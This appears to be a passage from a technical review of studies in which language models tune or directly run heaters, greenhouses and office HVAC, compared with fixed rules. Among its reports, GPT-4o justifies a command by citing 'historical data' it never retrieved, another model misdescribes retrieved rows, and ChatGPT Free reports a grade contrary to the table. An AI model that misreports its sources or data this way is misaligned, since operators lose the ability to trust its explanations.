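| Gemini Flash | fail | fail | fail | fail | 0 of 4 |

Five of the six models passed the one-stage case, while only three passed each of the three-stage cases. Gemini Think got stuck in an endless loop during the evaluation, and its scores come from a new run after a reset.

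### Seven kinds of failure

Kanagawa sorts the nine failures into seven types:

| Type | What happened |
|---|---|
| Wrong test for a label | Gemini Flash averaged VB with B because B's grade reached 0.7, although only VB had the highest grade |
| Missed tie | Gemini Flash used one label where two tied |
| Misread table (three cases) | Gemini Think took output row 22 instead of 21, giving 25 instead of 20; Copilot Smart put α₁ in the wrong row; Gemini Flash overlooked the label with the highest grade |
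| Table value ignored | ChatGPT Free used the label M, whose grade was 0 |
| Skipped averaging | Copilot Think Deeper found both tied labels but used only B, giving 18 instead of 15 |
| Invented row | Gemini Flash cited row 19 of a table that ends at row 8 |
| Failure to stop | Copilot Smart found the right correction in stage II, then went on to stage IV |

A small misreading can have a large effect. Copilot Smart put 23.97 in row 22, which covers 25 to 30. Two labels tie on that row, so a model that followed every later rule correctly would get a correction of 30 instead of 20. A validator that checked only the permitted range, 0 to 35, would accept the 30. The oven's controller could correct a wrong action at the next reading, but a wrong gain remains until someone retunes the controller.

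Gemini Flash may have taken the invented row from the wrong table while reading the right label. In stage IV's output table, the label B does peak at row 19.

The prompt contributed to Copilot Smart's failure to stop. The reason given in the model's output for the extra stage was that the output format always requires a ΔKi label (a label for the correction to Ki). The format did list this label for every step, even though only stage IV corrects Ki. In this case the extra calculation gave a correction of zero, so the right correction to Kd still stood. A schema with one field for the gain's name and one for its correction would have removed the conflict.

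The specification itself contains inconsistencies. One worked example gives output row 18 a value of 15, but the table gives it 12. Stages I and II average all labels graded 0.8 or higher, while stages III and IV average only labels that tie for the highest grade. Gemini Flash's mistake in test 1 appears to have been applying the rule from stages I and II in stage IV. Claude Sonnet 4.6 handled these inconsistencies, but a test of exact compliance should use a document without any.

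### The follow-up test

Kanagawa ran a second trial and reported results for two of the models. Gemini Flash failed all four cases again, although it had shown in conversation that it understood the rules. *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (2026) found a similar gap in other rule-following tasks. A model acting as judge gave GPT-4o's failed answers 4.09 out of 5 for understanding the terms but 3.21 for applying the rules.

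ChatGPT Free chose the label M in test 2 again, this time giving its grade as 1.0 instead of 0. Kanagawa calls this "active data tampering", but his paper gives two accounts of it. In one, the model read the grade correctly as 0 and changed it to 1.0 moments later. In the other, it gave 0 in the first trial and 1.0 in the second. A change within a single answer would be more troubling, because the model would have contradicted a value it had just reported. A change between trials could be an ordinary misreading, since M does have a grade of 1.0 in row 13. Code could catch either change by looking up the grade.

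### Does one perfect score refute the claim?

Kanagawa argues that the failures occur because language models pick likely tokens and have no dependable store for intermediate results, so he doesn't expect better prompts or further training to fix them. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 also generates text token by token, and it made no mistakes. Kanagawa says it must treat specifications as binding constraints, unlike the other models.

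Four cases can't support that explanation. The other models apart from Gemini Flash passed 11 of 16, and with Claude Sonnet 4.6 included the figure is 15 of 20, or 75%. If all five were equally good and each had a 75% chance of passing any case, at least one would get a perfect score with probability

$$
1-(1-0.75^4)^5 \approx 0.85 .
$$

A model that passes four times out of four could still have an error rate of up to about 53%, by the calculation used for the heater. The evidence against Gemini Flash is stronger, because it failed eight times out of eight.

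Kanagawa defends the small number of cases because they cover every route through the stages. However, many of the mistakes were in the lookups, and the rows for the five ratios make about 227,000 combinations, far more than he tested. He also tested consumer chat products and identifies most of them only by names such as "ChatGPT Free", so other researchers can't be sure of running the same models. His test shows that several widely available assistants made serious mistakes on this task in early 2026, but it doesn't establish how often they do so or why.

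*LLM-as-Code* (2026) makes a narrower argument, that a loop in a program runs exactly as many times as the code specifies, whereas a model that samples its next step can't guarantee this. That is a good reason to leave loops and branches to code, but a model without the guarantee may still have a very low error rate. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a proof that transformers, the type of network behind these models, can in principle carry out any algorithm. However, only measurement can show whether a trained model will do so reliably.

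### Longer procedures

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) measured how many simple steps a model can carry out in a row. The models had a table that assigned numbers to common words, and they had to look up the words they received and add their numbers to a running total. Most could do one step almost perfectly, but when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best model in the first group, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns.

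The models did much better when they reasoned before answering. The next table gives the longest list of words each model could add up in one go with at least 80% accuracy.

| Model | Steps |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude-4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

If errors were independent and equally likely at every step, GPT-5's result would mean about one error in 10,000 steps. At that rate, a heater controller that makes one decision a minute would make an error about once a week. These models date from 2025, so newer ones may well do better, but the task is simpler than one with branches or early exits.

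Sinha and colleagues also found that earlier mistakes lead models to make more. The more wrong answers they put into the record of earlier turns, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models had the same weakness, but Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not, and removing the history helped the others. Kanagawa evaluated each model in a single session. If all four cases shared one conversation, an early mistake by Gemini Flash could have made its later ones more likely. The effect of earlier mistakes is a reason to include only the necessary history in each of a controller's prompts.

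*When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi et al., 2026) tested 15 models on written arithmetic procedures, such as "add the first two numbers, then divide by the second". Across 55,000 examples, average accuracy fell from 63% on five-step procedures to 20% on 95-step ones. Accuracy also fell by 24 percentage points when steps could use results from up to seven steps back. The models increasingly skipped steps, and the share of outputs with a readable answer fell by about 25 percentage points. The models almost never corrected a wrong first answer.

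These averages don't fit a fixed error rate per step. If errors were independent and equally likely at each step, 63% accuracy over five steps would fall to about 0.02% over 95 steps, but the average there was 20%. The averages combine strong and weak models, and easy and hard calculations. Accuracy was about 35 points lower on multiplication and division than on addition and subtraction, and some products exceeded 10¹⁹⁰. Kanagawa's procedure needs almost no arithmetic, so the part of the decline due to hard calculations is weak evidence of how models would perform on it. Panda and colleagues also didn't test commercial frontier models or branching rules.

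### A million steps without an error

A model can complete a very long procedure if software divides the work and checks each part. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves. A model with a 1% error rate per move would be expected to fail after about 100 moves.

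Their system, MAKER, asks for one move at a time and gives the model only what that move requires. It discards suspicious outputs, such as badly formatted ones, because a formatting mistake can be a sign of faulty reasoning. It then repeats the request until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability *p* and all its errors are the same wrong answer, the right answer wins with probability

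$$
\frac{p^k}{p^k+(1-p)^k}.
$$

At *p* = 0.99, a lead of three votes leaves one error in about 970,000 moves, so a full game would contain about one error. A lead of four leaves one error in 96 million moves, and a full game would then have no errors about 99% of the time. MAKER completed the game without an error using relatively small models that don't reason at length.

Voting only works if the right answer is more likely than any wrong one, and if repeated requests can give different answers. It would probably not have helped Gemini Flash, which failed every case twice, or ChatGPT Free in test 2, where it chose the same wrong label both times. Voting also multiplies the number of model calls, even though a short program can solve the puzzle.

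Both this system and *Closed-Loop Graph Algorithm Execution with Small Language Models* (2026) prompt the model for one action at a time. In the latter, however, code applies each action and tracks the state, so the model can choose a wrong action but can't corrupt the recorded state.

*More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (2026) gives the model even less to do. The model extracts facts from free-text medical records and fixed code applies the clinical guideline, so the same facts always lead to the same decision. This division of work would suit a PID controller if an engineer described the controller's behaviour in words. Kanagawa's procedure starts from five numbers, so a language model has nothing to extract, and his program already turns those numbers into the right correction.

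## Language models setting the power of real heaters

Kanagawa could mark every answer right or wrong because his program had already computed the correct one. When a model sets the heater power itself, there is no precomputed answer to check against. Two university groups have instead measured the resulting temperatures on laboratory hardware. At the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, GPT-4o controlled the heater and fan of a miniature greenhouse. At Imperial College London, GPT-3.5 set the power of two small heaters while a fan cooled one of them. OpenAI has since replaced both models with several newer generations. Each group published a follow-up in July 2026, but these appear to have used only simulations, so they don't update the hardware results.

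### GPT-4o in a small greenhouse

The greenhouse in *Large Language Models for Control* is an acrylic box measuring 50 × 50 × 60 cm, with a live plant, a 100 W heater and fans that exchange air with the room. At each step, GPT-4o had to return a heater setting from 0 to 100% in 5% increments, an on/off setting for the fan, and a short explanation. The goal was to follow a target temperature that rose and fell during the run.

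In one version, GPT-4o worked alone. In another it could query a database of earlier runs, and in others it could test settings on a model that predicted the resulting temperatures. The researchers built three of these models: a linear formula, a neural network trained on past sequences (an LSTM), and a hybrid that adds a learned correction to a physics equation. They also ran each version with a second prompt, which put minimal fan use first and accuracy second. They describe how the versions ranked but give few figures.

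| Help for GPT-4o | Tracking with the first prompt | Effect of discouraging the fan |
|---|---|---|
| none | reasonable, with little fan use | small |
| past data | among the lowest errors | small |
| neural network | among the lowest errors | less fan use, larger errors when the target fell |
| linear formula or hybrid | middling | less fan use, larger errors when the target fell |

Giving GPT-4o more help, such as a predictive model, didn't reliably improve control. With the second prompt, GPT-4o alone performed almost as well as the two best versions, and some versions with a predictive model kept oscillating near the target.

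### Why discouraging the fan worsened the cooling

The heater can only warm the box, so the fan does most of the cooling. Østensen, Mino Calero and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Interpretable Controllers for Dynamical Systems*, fitted a simple physics equation to measurements from a box of the same size. The predictions they print imply roughly the following change in temperature per minute:

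$$
\Delta T \approx 0.26\,h - 0.039\,f\,(T - T_{\text{out}}) .
$$

Here *h* is the heater setting from 0 to 1, *f* is 1 when the fan is on and 0 when it is off, and *T*<sub>out</sub> is the temperature outside the box. At 30 °C inside and 22.6 °C outside, the fan would cool the box by 2 °C in about eight minutes. With the fan off, the equation gives no cooling, although a real box slowly loses some heat through its walls.

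Making minimal fan use the first priority in a prompt means accepting a box that is too warm whenever the target temperature falls. Such a prompt also doesn't specify how much accuracy the operator would give up. A limit such as "leave the fan off unless the box is more than 0.5 °C too warm" would specify this, and fixed code could apply it.

Østensen and colleagues tried the same kind of instruction with five models over about six hours. Qwen-3 14B, an open-weight model, had an average error of 0.086 °C without the instruction and 0.104 °C with it. GPT-4o became much less accurate and had trouble cooling the box after each temperature peak. Discouraging use of the heater instead had a far worse effect on Mistral 7B, a smaller model, which nearly stopped heating and tried to control the temperature with the fan. Its average error was 6.5 °C.

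The smallest models sometimes got the direction of an effect wrong, even though the prompt stated that the heater raises the temperature and the fan lowers it. When the box was 5 °C too warm, Phi-4 Mini chose full heat and wrote that this would lower the temperature. Gemma-3 1B turned on the fan to warm a cold box. These commands were all within the permitted range.

### Choosing from a list of predictions

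A predictive model can give a language model good information that it then misreads. The researchers behind *Large Language Models for Control* show two cases in which the box was at 27 °C and the target was 30 °C. GPT-4o tried four heater settings with the fan off and received these predicted temperatures:

| Heater setting | Neural network | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 26.80 °C | 27.60 °C |
| 50% | 28.43 °C | 28.43 °C |
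| 80% | 28.93 °C | 28.83 °C |
| 100% | 30.08 °C | 28.97 °C |

With the hybrid, GPT-4o chose 100%, which gave the closest prediction. With the neural network, it chose 80% because, according to the published summary of its reasoning, that setting came closest to 30 °C. But 80% would have left the box more than 1 °C too cold, while 100% missed the target by 0.08 °C. The summary also mentioned a risk of overshooting, but 0.08 °C is too small to matter here. The researchers count this case as a success. One line of code that picks the prediction nearest the target would have chosen 100% both times.

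### Comparison with other controllers

*Hybrid Modeling, Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning, and Large Language Model Driven Control* (Rasheed, Ravik and San, 2025) compared the GPT-4o controllers with model predictive control and with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. Model predictive control had the lowest error on the real box. The GPT-4o controllers' errors varied widely, but the best one tracked the target about as well as model predictive control while using the heater and fan more. The reinforcement-learning controller kept the fan on for most of the run, so the heater continuously had to offset the fan's cooling.

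The temperature sensor was accurate only to within 0.5 °C, and Rasheed and colleagues conclude that it is difficult to call any controller superior. GPT-4o lost little accuracy when they discouraged the use of the actuators, but this comparison isn't quite fair because GPT-4o's prompt discouraged only the fan, whereas the other two controllers were also penalized for using the heater.

The stronger argument for GPT-4o is that it needed little preparation. Someone had to build a mathematical model for model predictive control, and the reinforcement-learning controller was trained for 100,000 steps in simulation. GPT-4o needed a prompt and, in some versions, access to a database or predictive model.

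### The failed query

In one documented case, GPT-4o also gave a bad command after failing to get the data it needed. The box was at 28.4 °C, the target was 31 °C and the air outside was at 22.6 °C. The prompt included an instruction to use an earlier run under model predictive control as a guide.

1. GPT-4o queried the database for the start and end of that run and got both times.
2. It needed a second query for the temperatures, heater settings and fan states between those times, but this query failed and returned no rows.
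3. GPT-4o nevertheless ordered 75% heat with the fan on.
4. Its explanation cited "historical data", although it had retrieved none.

The researchers call the command arbitrary and note that it resembled GPT-4o's recent ones. They don't know why the query failed. In another case, GPT-4o did retrieve data from the same run, and the fan is off in every row the researchers print.

By the rough equation above, 75% heat warms the box by about 0.20 °C per minute and the fan cools it by about 0.23 °C per minute, so the box would cool slightly and eventually settle near 27.6 °C. Even full heat would leave it at about 29.3 °C with the fan on. With the fan off, 75% heat would reach the target in about 13 minutes, ignoring losses through the walls.

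A range check would have passed this command, because the heater accepts any multiple of 5% from 0 to 100% and the fan accepts on or off. Each setting also makes sense on its own, 75% heat for a cold box and a running fan for a hot one. The mistake was to use both when the box was too cold and the outside air was colder still, and checking each value separately can't detect that.

A one-minute failure would hardly matter, because the box would cool by only a few hundredths of a degree and GPT-4o could query the database again at the next step. If the database were unavailable all night, the failure could recur at every step.

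The researchers suggest a rule that blocks any action unless the query has returned at least one row. Fixed code can count rows reliably, so the rule would have stopped this command. It wouldn't stop a model that retrieves data and then ignores or misreads it. Østensen and colleagues show a case with the box at 25 °C, the target at 28 °C and the outside air at 22 °C. The query succeeded, but the model still recommended 50% heat with the fan on, even though it wrote in its explanation that the fan would offset the heating. By the same equation, the box would settle at about 25.3 °C.

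The model in that case also described the earlier run as having no heat and a constantly running fan. But the rows in the 2025 paper, from the same six-hour period, record the heater at between 42% and 100% and the fan as off. Either the database had changed or the model misdescribed what it retrieved. The software should therefore store the retrieved rows as well as the model's summary of them.

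A physics-based check would have caught both commands. If the box is below its target temperature and the outside air is colder than the box, code can reject any command that turns the fan on. This rule needs only three temperatures, which the software already has. But it covers only one kind of mistake, and would accept a command for 5% heat in a box that needs 75%.

### Recovery plans for state machines

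In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, the Imperial College group (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025) built its system around checking the model's proposals and asking again. The group first tested this on planning, with no physical equipment. It used state machines, which describe a system as a set of states and the allowed moves between them. A pump, for example, might go from "blocked" to "stopped" and from "stopped" to "running", but not straight from "blocked" to "running".

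The model received a randomly generated state machine and had to produce a sequence of allowed moves from a starting state, which represented a fault, to a goal state, which represented normal operation. For example, if state 1 leads only to state 2, and state 2 leads only to state 0, a plan to get from 1 to 0 must go through 2.

A simulator followed each proposed plan move by move and reported the first move that wasn't allowed. A validation step then rejected the plan, and the model received a new prompt describing the error and requesting another plan, up to five times. The abstract lists 180 state machines, but the results cover 20 machines at each of ten sizes, or 200 in total. The largest had 25 states and 300 allowed moves.

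| Model | First plan valid, all sizes | Valid after retries, all sizes | First plan valid, largest size | Valid after retries, largest size | Average time, largest size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 53% | 61% | 25% | 30% | 36.9 s |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84% | 100% | 85% | 100% | 3.0 s |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 100% | 80% | 100% | 4.3 s |

Renewed prompting corrected every invalid first plan from the two OpenAI models, but only about a sixth of those from Llama 3.2. If each of its attempts on the largest machines had an independent 25% chance of success, six attempts would succeed with probability

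$$
1-0.75^6 \approx 0.82 ,
$$

or 82% of the time. It actually succeeded 30% of the time, so its retries were far from independent. Vyas and Mercangöz found the reason in the plans themselves. The renewed prompts told the models to avoid the paths they had already tried, but most retries produced the same paths again. They call this a failure to follow instructions, not a hallucination, because the prompt contained everything the model needed. Their settings may have contributed, since they used a sampling temperature of zero.

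The design's main strength is the simulator's exact check, which no invalid plan could pass. But an ordinary search algorithm finds a valid plan whenever one exists, and can guarantee the shortest. On average, GPT-4o's plans were up to half a move longer than the shortest. The benchmark measures how well a model can plan, but a plant with a complete list of allowed moves wouldn't need a model to plan them.

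### Two heaters against a PID controller

For the second test, Vyas and Mercangöz used two small circuit boards with heaters, placed far enough apart that they wouldn't warm each other. A fan blew on one heater throughout to imitate a fault. Every 30 seconds, the controller had to choose each heater's power, from 0 to 0.3 W, to keep the average of the two temperatures at a setpoint.

The model received the temperatures and the heaters' physical properties, such as their mass and surface area, and proposed two power values. One check tested whether these values would bring the average temperature closer to the setpoint, and another tested whether they were within the power limits. If either check failed, the software prompted the model again. When the attempts ran out, the software applied the best proposal so far, although in the group's general design a fallback or a human operator takes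 over at that point.

Only GPT-3.5 controlled the real heaters, while the other models controlled a simulated copy. The table gives the average error over time, in degrees, and how many times each check caused the model to be prompted again.

| Controller | Heaters | Average error | Renewed prompts: temperature / power |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID | real | 0.76 | none |
| GPT-3.5 | real | 1.03 | 39 / 20 |
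| PID | simulated | 0.21 | none |
| GPT-3.5 | simulated | 0.62 | 19 / 0 |
| GPT-4o | simulated | 0.82 | 32 / 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | simulated | 1.29 | 13 / 0 |
| Llama 3.2 | simulated | 1.88 | 3 / 9 |
| Llama 3 8B | simulated | 2.12 | 2 / 6 |

Vyas and Mercangöz describe the performance as similar to PID. GPT-3.5's average error was 35% larger than PID's on the real heaters, which many uses could tolerate, but about three times as large in simulation. GPT-4o, a newer and generally stronger model, made smoother adjustments but had a larger error than GPT-3.5.

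The Llama models had the fewest rejections on temperature but also the largest errors. This was possible because the temperature check accepted any proposal that was predicted to bring the average closer to the setpoint. A proposal could pass if it offered only a tiny improvement, and a bad one could pass if the prediction was wrong.

Vyas and Mercangöz claim in their abstract that removing the loop of checking and reprompting showed that it was critical. But they give no results for a run without the loop, so readers cannot calculate how much it reduced the temperature error.

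### Errors in the physics

Many of the bad proposals came from poor predictions of how the heaters would warm up. In one case, the model gave both heaters 0.25 W without accounting for one already being hotter, and that heater overheated. In another, it calculated the energy going into each heater but left out the heat lost to the room.

Vyas and Mercangöz compared a language model's predictions with the correct solution of the heat equation. Between the 3rd and the 30th second, the correct temperature rose by 0.53 °C, while the model's prediction rose by 3.74 °C. By the end, the prediction was 3.31 °C too high. A controller that relies on such predictions will tend to set the power too low.

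They attribute another error to the model taking one large step where the equation needs many small ones. A more basic fault is that the printed calculation predicts that a heater at 16.3 °C in a 20 °C room will cool to 11.6 °C. Nothing in the setup can cool a heater below room temperature, so a simple comparison in code would have caught the error. Code can also solve the heat equation, so the model wouldn't need to.

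Some of the group's prompts were also confusing, so poor answers to them are partly the prompt writer's fault. One prompt gave the heater range as both 0 to 1 W and 0 to 0.3 W. Another asked for a power value but also told the model to answer only yes or no.

### When the answer comes too late

On the real heaters, GPT-3.5 and its checks took 34.2 seconds per decision on average, and the slowest decision took 72.7 seconds. Each decision was meant for the next 30 seconds, so that period was usually nearly over or already past when the command arrived. Until then, the heaters stayed at the old power. Vyas and Mercangöz explain that the temperature then no longer matched the model's predictions, so the model had to be prompted again more often, which made the delays even longer.

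The simulated heaters paused while the model made each decision, which took 12.5 seconds on average. Pausing them made the experiments easier to repeat, but removed one of the main problems with using a language model on real equipment, which keeps running while the model decides.

An earlier experiment by the same researchers isolates the effect of delay better, because the model only had to apply an on-off rule. In *Autonomous Industrial Control using an Agentic Framework with Large Language Models*, Vyas and Mercangöz had four OpenAI models control a real heater for 40 minutes, switching it off above 27 °C and on below 25 °C. A validator checked each action against the rule, and the model was prompted again after a wrong action.

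| Model | Correct at first | Correct after retries | Decisions in 40 minutes | Time outside 25 to 27 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 60.0% | 85.3% | 423 | 949 s |
| GPT-4o-mini | 72.5% | 90.0% | 394 | 931 s |
| GPT-4 | 93.8% | 96.1% | 128 | 1,337 s |
| GPT-4o | 99.6% | 99.8% | 554 | 1,174 s |

Renewed prompting corrected 107 of GPT-3.5's 169 wrong actions. It could add little for GPT-4o, which made only two mistakes. (The figures for GPT-4o-mini are less certain because its published counts don't add up.)

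GPT-4 followed the rule far better than GPT-3.5 but controlled the temperature worse. It made a decision about every 19 seconds, compared with every 6 seconds for GPT-3.5, and the heater kept its last setting during each wait, so a correct command can arrive too late to prevent an overshoot.

Delay doesn't fully explain the poor temperature control. GPT-4o was both the fastest and the most accurate model, yet the temperature was outside the range for almost half its run. Vyas and Mercangöz didn't run the coded rule on the same heater, so their results don't show how much of the overshoot came from the heater's stored heat, which makes ordinary thermostats overshoot too.

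### Renewed prompting with the rule as a last resort

Mercangöz and Vyas also worked on a follow-up, *Closed-Loop Control with Rule-Aligned Small Language Models and Multi-Agent Self-Correction* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tried to make the loop faster with a small model that runs locally. The team trained the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to follow a set of heating and cooling rules in a simulated room. With renewed prompting, training raised the model's agreement with the rules from 39.5% to 91.5%.

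On a separate set of 1,500 decisions, the small trained model agreed with the rules 96.7% of the time and took 3.84 seconds on average. GPT-4o agreed 93.1% of the time and took 4.50 seconds, while DeepSeek-V3 agreed 98.5% of the time and took 6.28 seconds. The small model was faster than GPT-4o even though it needed more than twice as many renewed prompts. This is good evidence for using a small specialised model instead of a large general one, at least for rules it was trained on.

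Wang and colleagues also report that the small model kept the room's temperature almost the same as the coded rules did. Their published algorithm should produce this match even with a model that is always wrong, because it computes the correct action at every step, rejects anything else, and uses the correct action itself when the retries run out. The 91.5% presumably counts only the steps at which the model found the correct action before the code took over.

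## Language models compared with fixed rules in buildings and crops

The laboratory heaters each had one or two temperatures to control. In an office building, one command affects several rooms, and in a wheat field the result of a decision may take months to appear. This leaves a language model more room to improve on a fixed program. In simulations comparing the two, the outcome depends heavily on how good the fixed program is.

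### Sensor values as sentences

In an early attempt, *Pre-Trained Large Language Models for Industrial Control*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 heat and cool a simulated office in the climate of International Falls, Minnesota. The simulator describes the building as a list of numbers giving each room's temperature, then the outdoor temperature, sunshine, ground temperature and heat from occupants. Code rounded each number and put it on a labelled line, so a room at 21.3 °C appeared in the prompt as "Room 1: 21 degrees Celsius". GPT-4 answered with a whole number for each room, up to 100 for full heating, which code converted into a valve opening.

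The score combined energy use and comfort:

$$
\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i |a_i|\right)+\alpha\left(1-\frac{1}{22\,n}\sum_i (t_i-22)^2\right)
$$

Here *n* is the number of rooms, *a*<sub>i</sub> the valve opening in room *i*, *t*<sub>i</sub> its temperature and *α* the weight given to comfort. Rounding raised GPT-4's average score from 1.07 to 1.16, which Song and colleagues attribute to the model's difficulty with decimals. The lost precision had little effect on the score, because a half-degree error in every room lowers the comfort term by only 0.5²/22, or about 0.01. Newer models don't seem to need rounding.

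GPT-4's best score was 1.23, when the prompt included its last four actions and their results. A reinforcement-learning controller scored 1.21 after 100 million training steps, and model predictive control scored 1.35 with perfect knowledge of the coming outdoor temperatures. The study didn't test a fixed rule, so it doesn't show whether GPT-4 was better than an ordinary thermostat.

### Guideline 36 in a four-zone office

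Shioda and colleagues used a much stronger fixed program for the simulated office with seven actuators. They adapted it from Guideline 36, a set of control sequences published by ASHRAE, the American society of heating and air-conditioning engineers.

One central unit serves all four zones. It mixes outdoor air with air returning from the rooms, cools the mixture and blows it through ducts. A damper at each zone controls how much air enters. More air cools a warm room but takes more fan power and changes the flow to the other rooms. More outdoor air dilutes the carbon dioxide (CO₂) that people breathe out, but on a hot day the unit has to do more cooling.

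The fixed program handles this with four linked loops. Each zone's damper follows its temperature, and the outdoor-air damper follows the highest CO₂ reading. The other two loops set the duct pressure and the temperature of the supplied air by a method called Trim and Respond. A damper more than 95% open counts as a request for pressure. With *R*<sub>k</sub> requests at step *k*, the pressure setpoint *p*, in pascals, changes every two minutes:

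$$
p_{k+1} = \begin{cases} \max(250,\; p_k - 12) & \text{if } R_k = 0 \\ \min(600,\; p_k + 12\,R_k) & \text{if } R_k > 0 \end{cases}
$$

After ten minutes without a request, the program would have lowered the pressure from 500 to 440 Pa. If two zones then opened their dampers fully, it would raise the pressure to 464 Pa. The fan therefore supplies only about as much pressure as the zone with the highest demand requires, and the program needs no forecast or model of the building.

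The reinforcement-learning controller was trained on 10,000 runs of the same simulated office, with weather from July 2024. Its reward rose when temperatures were near 26 °C and fell with electricity use, high CO₂ and temperatures outside 25 to 27 °C. GPT-5 had no training on the building, but its prompt described the equipment and the limits and included some engineering advice.

### What GPT-5 saved

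Shioda and colleagues ran every controller on Tokyo weather from five weekdays, 28 July to 1 August 2025. The figures in the table cover only occupied hours, except those for electricity. The CO₂ excess adds up how far and for how long each zone exceeded 1,000 parts per million (ppm).

| Controller | Electricity (kWh) | Time at 25–27 °C | Time at or below 1,000 ppm | CO₂ excess (ppm-hours) | Highest CO₂ (ppm) |
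|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline 36 rules | 417.2 | 90.1% | 97.3% | 124.8 | 1,083 |
| Reinforcement learning | 398.6 | 97.6% | 99.98% | 0.2 | 1,007 |
| GPT-5 | 388.2 | 97.4% | 95.0% | 52.8 | 1,033 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 440.7 | 83.0% | 88.2% | 324.1 | 1,201 |
| gpt-oss-20b, fine-tuned | 443.6 | 79.8% | 87.5% | 350.7 | 1,180 |

With GPT-5 in control, the cooling system used 6.9% less electricity than with the fixed rules, and two repeat runs saved 7.4% and 6.8%. GPT-5 sent more chilled water through the cooling coil and ran the fan more slowly. Pump electricity nearly doubled, from 15.3 to 28.5 kWh, but fan electricity fell from 68.3 to 42.7 kWh. The prompt had stated that extra water flow usually takes less energy than extra fan speed, so part of the saving may be due to the engineer who wrote that advice. The researchers didn't test the prompt without it.

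The CO₂ figures also reflect the instructions. The fixed rules had a target of 950 ppm. In early runs with a target of 1,000 ppm, GPT-5 kept CO₂ near 900, so the researchers added a separate upper limit of 1,050. The final prompt also included an instruction to minimise outdoor air. GPT-5 then took in 7.8% less outdoor air than the fixed rules and stayed below 1,050 ppm in all three runs, but exceeded 1,000 more often. Less ventilation may explain some of its saving, although the reinforcement-learning controller also used less electricity than the fixed rules while bringing in 5.9% more outdoor air.

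The fixed rules did worst on the last day, which was cooler and more humid. They overcooled the rooms, and temperatures stayed within range only 71% of the time. Without that day, temperatures were within range about 94.8% of the time under the fixed rules and 96.7% under GPT-5, so most of GPT-5's advantage in comfort comes from one day. Over the other four days, GPT-5's CO₂ excess was slightly larger than that of the fixed rules, at 52.3 against 45.6 ppm-hours. Its electricity saving depends less on the last day and is 6.3% without it. Shioda and colleagues suggest that the rules' settings may need adjusting for different loads. An engineer who adjusted them might achieve part of GPT-5's improvement without a language model.

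GPT-5 was also too expensive for the energy it saved. It cost about $22.45 for the five days and saved 29 kWh, so electricity would have to cost about 78 cents per kWh for the saving to cover the fee. A larger building could save more with the same number of requests, and model prices may fall. In this office, the reinforcement-learning controller is the better choice for anyone who already has a simulator to train it in, though GPT-5 came close without any such training.

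### Training a smaller model on simulated results

A model that runs in the building would avoid the fee and keep the data on site. Shioda and colleagues therefore tried to improve gpt-oss-20b, a much smaller open-weight model from OpenAI. They didn't show it correct actions to copy, but scored its own proposals:

1. Code restored the simulated office to one of 30 saved moments.
2. The model proposed 16 sets of actuator commands.
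3. The simulator applied each valid set for five minutes, then let the reinforcement-learning controller run the office until six in the evening.
4. The total reward for the rest of the day, with later rewards counting slightly less, became the proposal's score.
5. Training made the better answers more likely and the others less likely.

If *R*<sub>j</sub> is the score of proposal *j*, its share of the training reward was

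$$
\frac{e^{R_j/0.05}}{\sum_\ell e^{R_\ell/0.05}} .
$$

The small divisor concentrates the reward. A proposal that scores 0.1 higher than another gets about seven times as much reward. The best of the 16 typically scored about 0.5 above the average, which gave it about 22,000 times the reward of a proposal with an average score, so nearly all the reward went to one or a few proposals.

The researchers had considered a much faster scoring method, which used the reinforcement-learning controller's own program for estimating future reward. Across 470 proposals, the program's estimates had a correlation of 0.9995 with the simulated totals, but it picked the best proposal at only 7 of 30 moments. Estimates can correlate almost perfectly with the totals and still rank proposals badly because future reward differs far more between moments than between proposals at the same moment.

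Training didn't help, even with exact scores. After 200 updates and 52 hours on a high-end graphics chip, the fine-tuned model used slightly more electricity than the original and kept the temperature in range less often. Both versions were worse than the fixed rules on every measure in the table.

One possible reason is that a score shows the model which proposal worked, but not what each damper or valve did. To test this, the researchers asked the models to predict temperatures and CO₂ five minutes ahead for a low and a high setting of one actuator. Without reasoning, gpt-oss-20b got the direction of the effect right at most 2.1% of the time, mainly because it predicted almost the same result for both settings. In one case, opening the outdoor-air damper wider lowered CO₂ by 63 ppm, but the model predicted 970.15 ppm for both settings. With reasoning, which it also used when controlling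 the office, it was right 42 to 60% of the time before training, depending on the actuator, and little better afterwards. GPT-5 was right 37 to 98% of the time without reasoning.

This fits the model's written reasoning, which includes the passage "we don't have dynamic model. We'll assume it's okay." But the researchers don't claim to know the cause. They trained the model once, with one random seed, and more proposals or a longer run might have worked. In their earlier study of a heat-storage system, where simple arithmetic gives the effect of each action, the same method brought a model within 0.7% of the optimum. As a next step, they propose training the model directly to predict what each command does.

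### A simpler rule and a map of the building

Bhatt and colleagues compared ThermoLLM, the supervisor that plans setpoints for five zones, with an easier baseline, a rule that only switches between summer and winter setpoints. They tested both for a week in each of six combinations of place and season. The comparison also included a reinforcement-learning controller and DARLIN, the language-model controller that summarises research literature. The table gives the share of readings taken during occupancy that fell outside the comfort range, based on a standard formula for how warm people feel.

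| Controller | Chicago, Jan. | Chicago, June | New York, Jan. | New York, June | Arizona, Jan. | Arizona, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal rule | 62% | 18% | 57% | 20% | 21% | 8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 31% | 23% | 32% | 24% | 16% | 11% |
| DARLIN | 13% | 21% | 14% | 22% | 15% | 13% |
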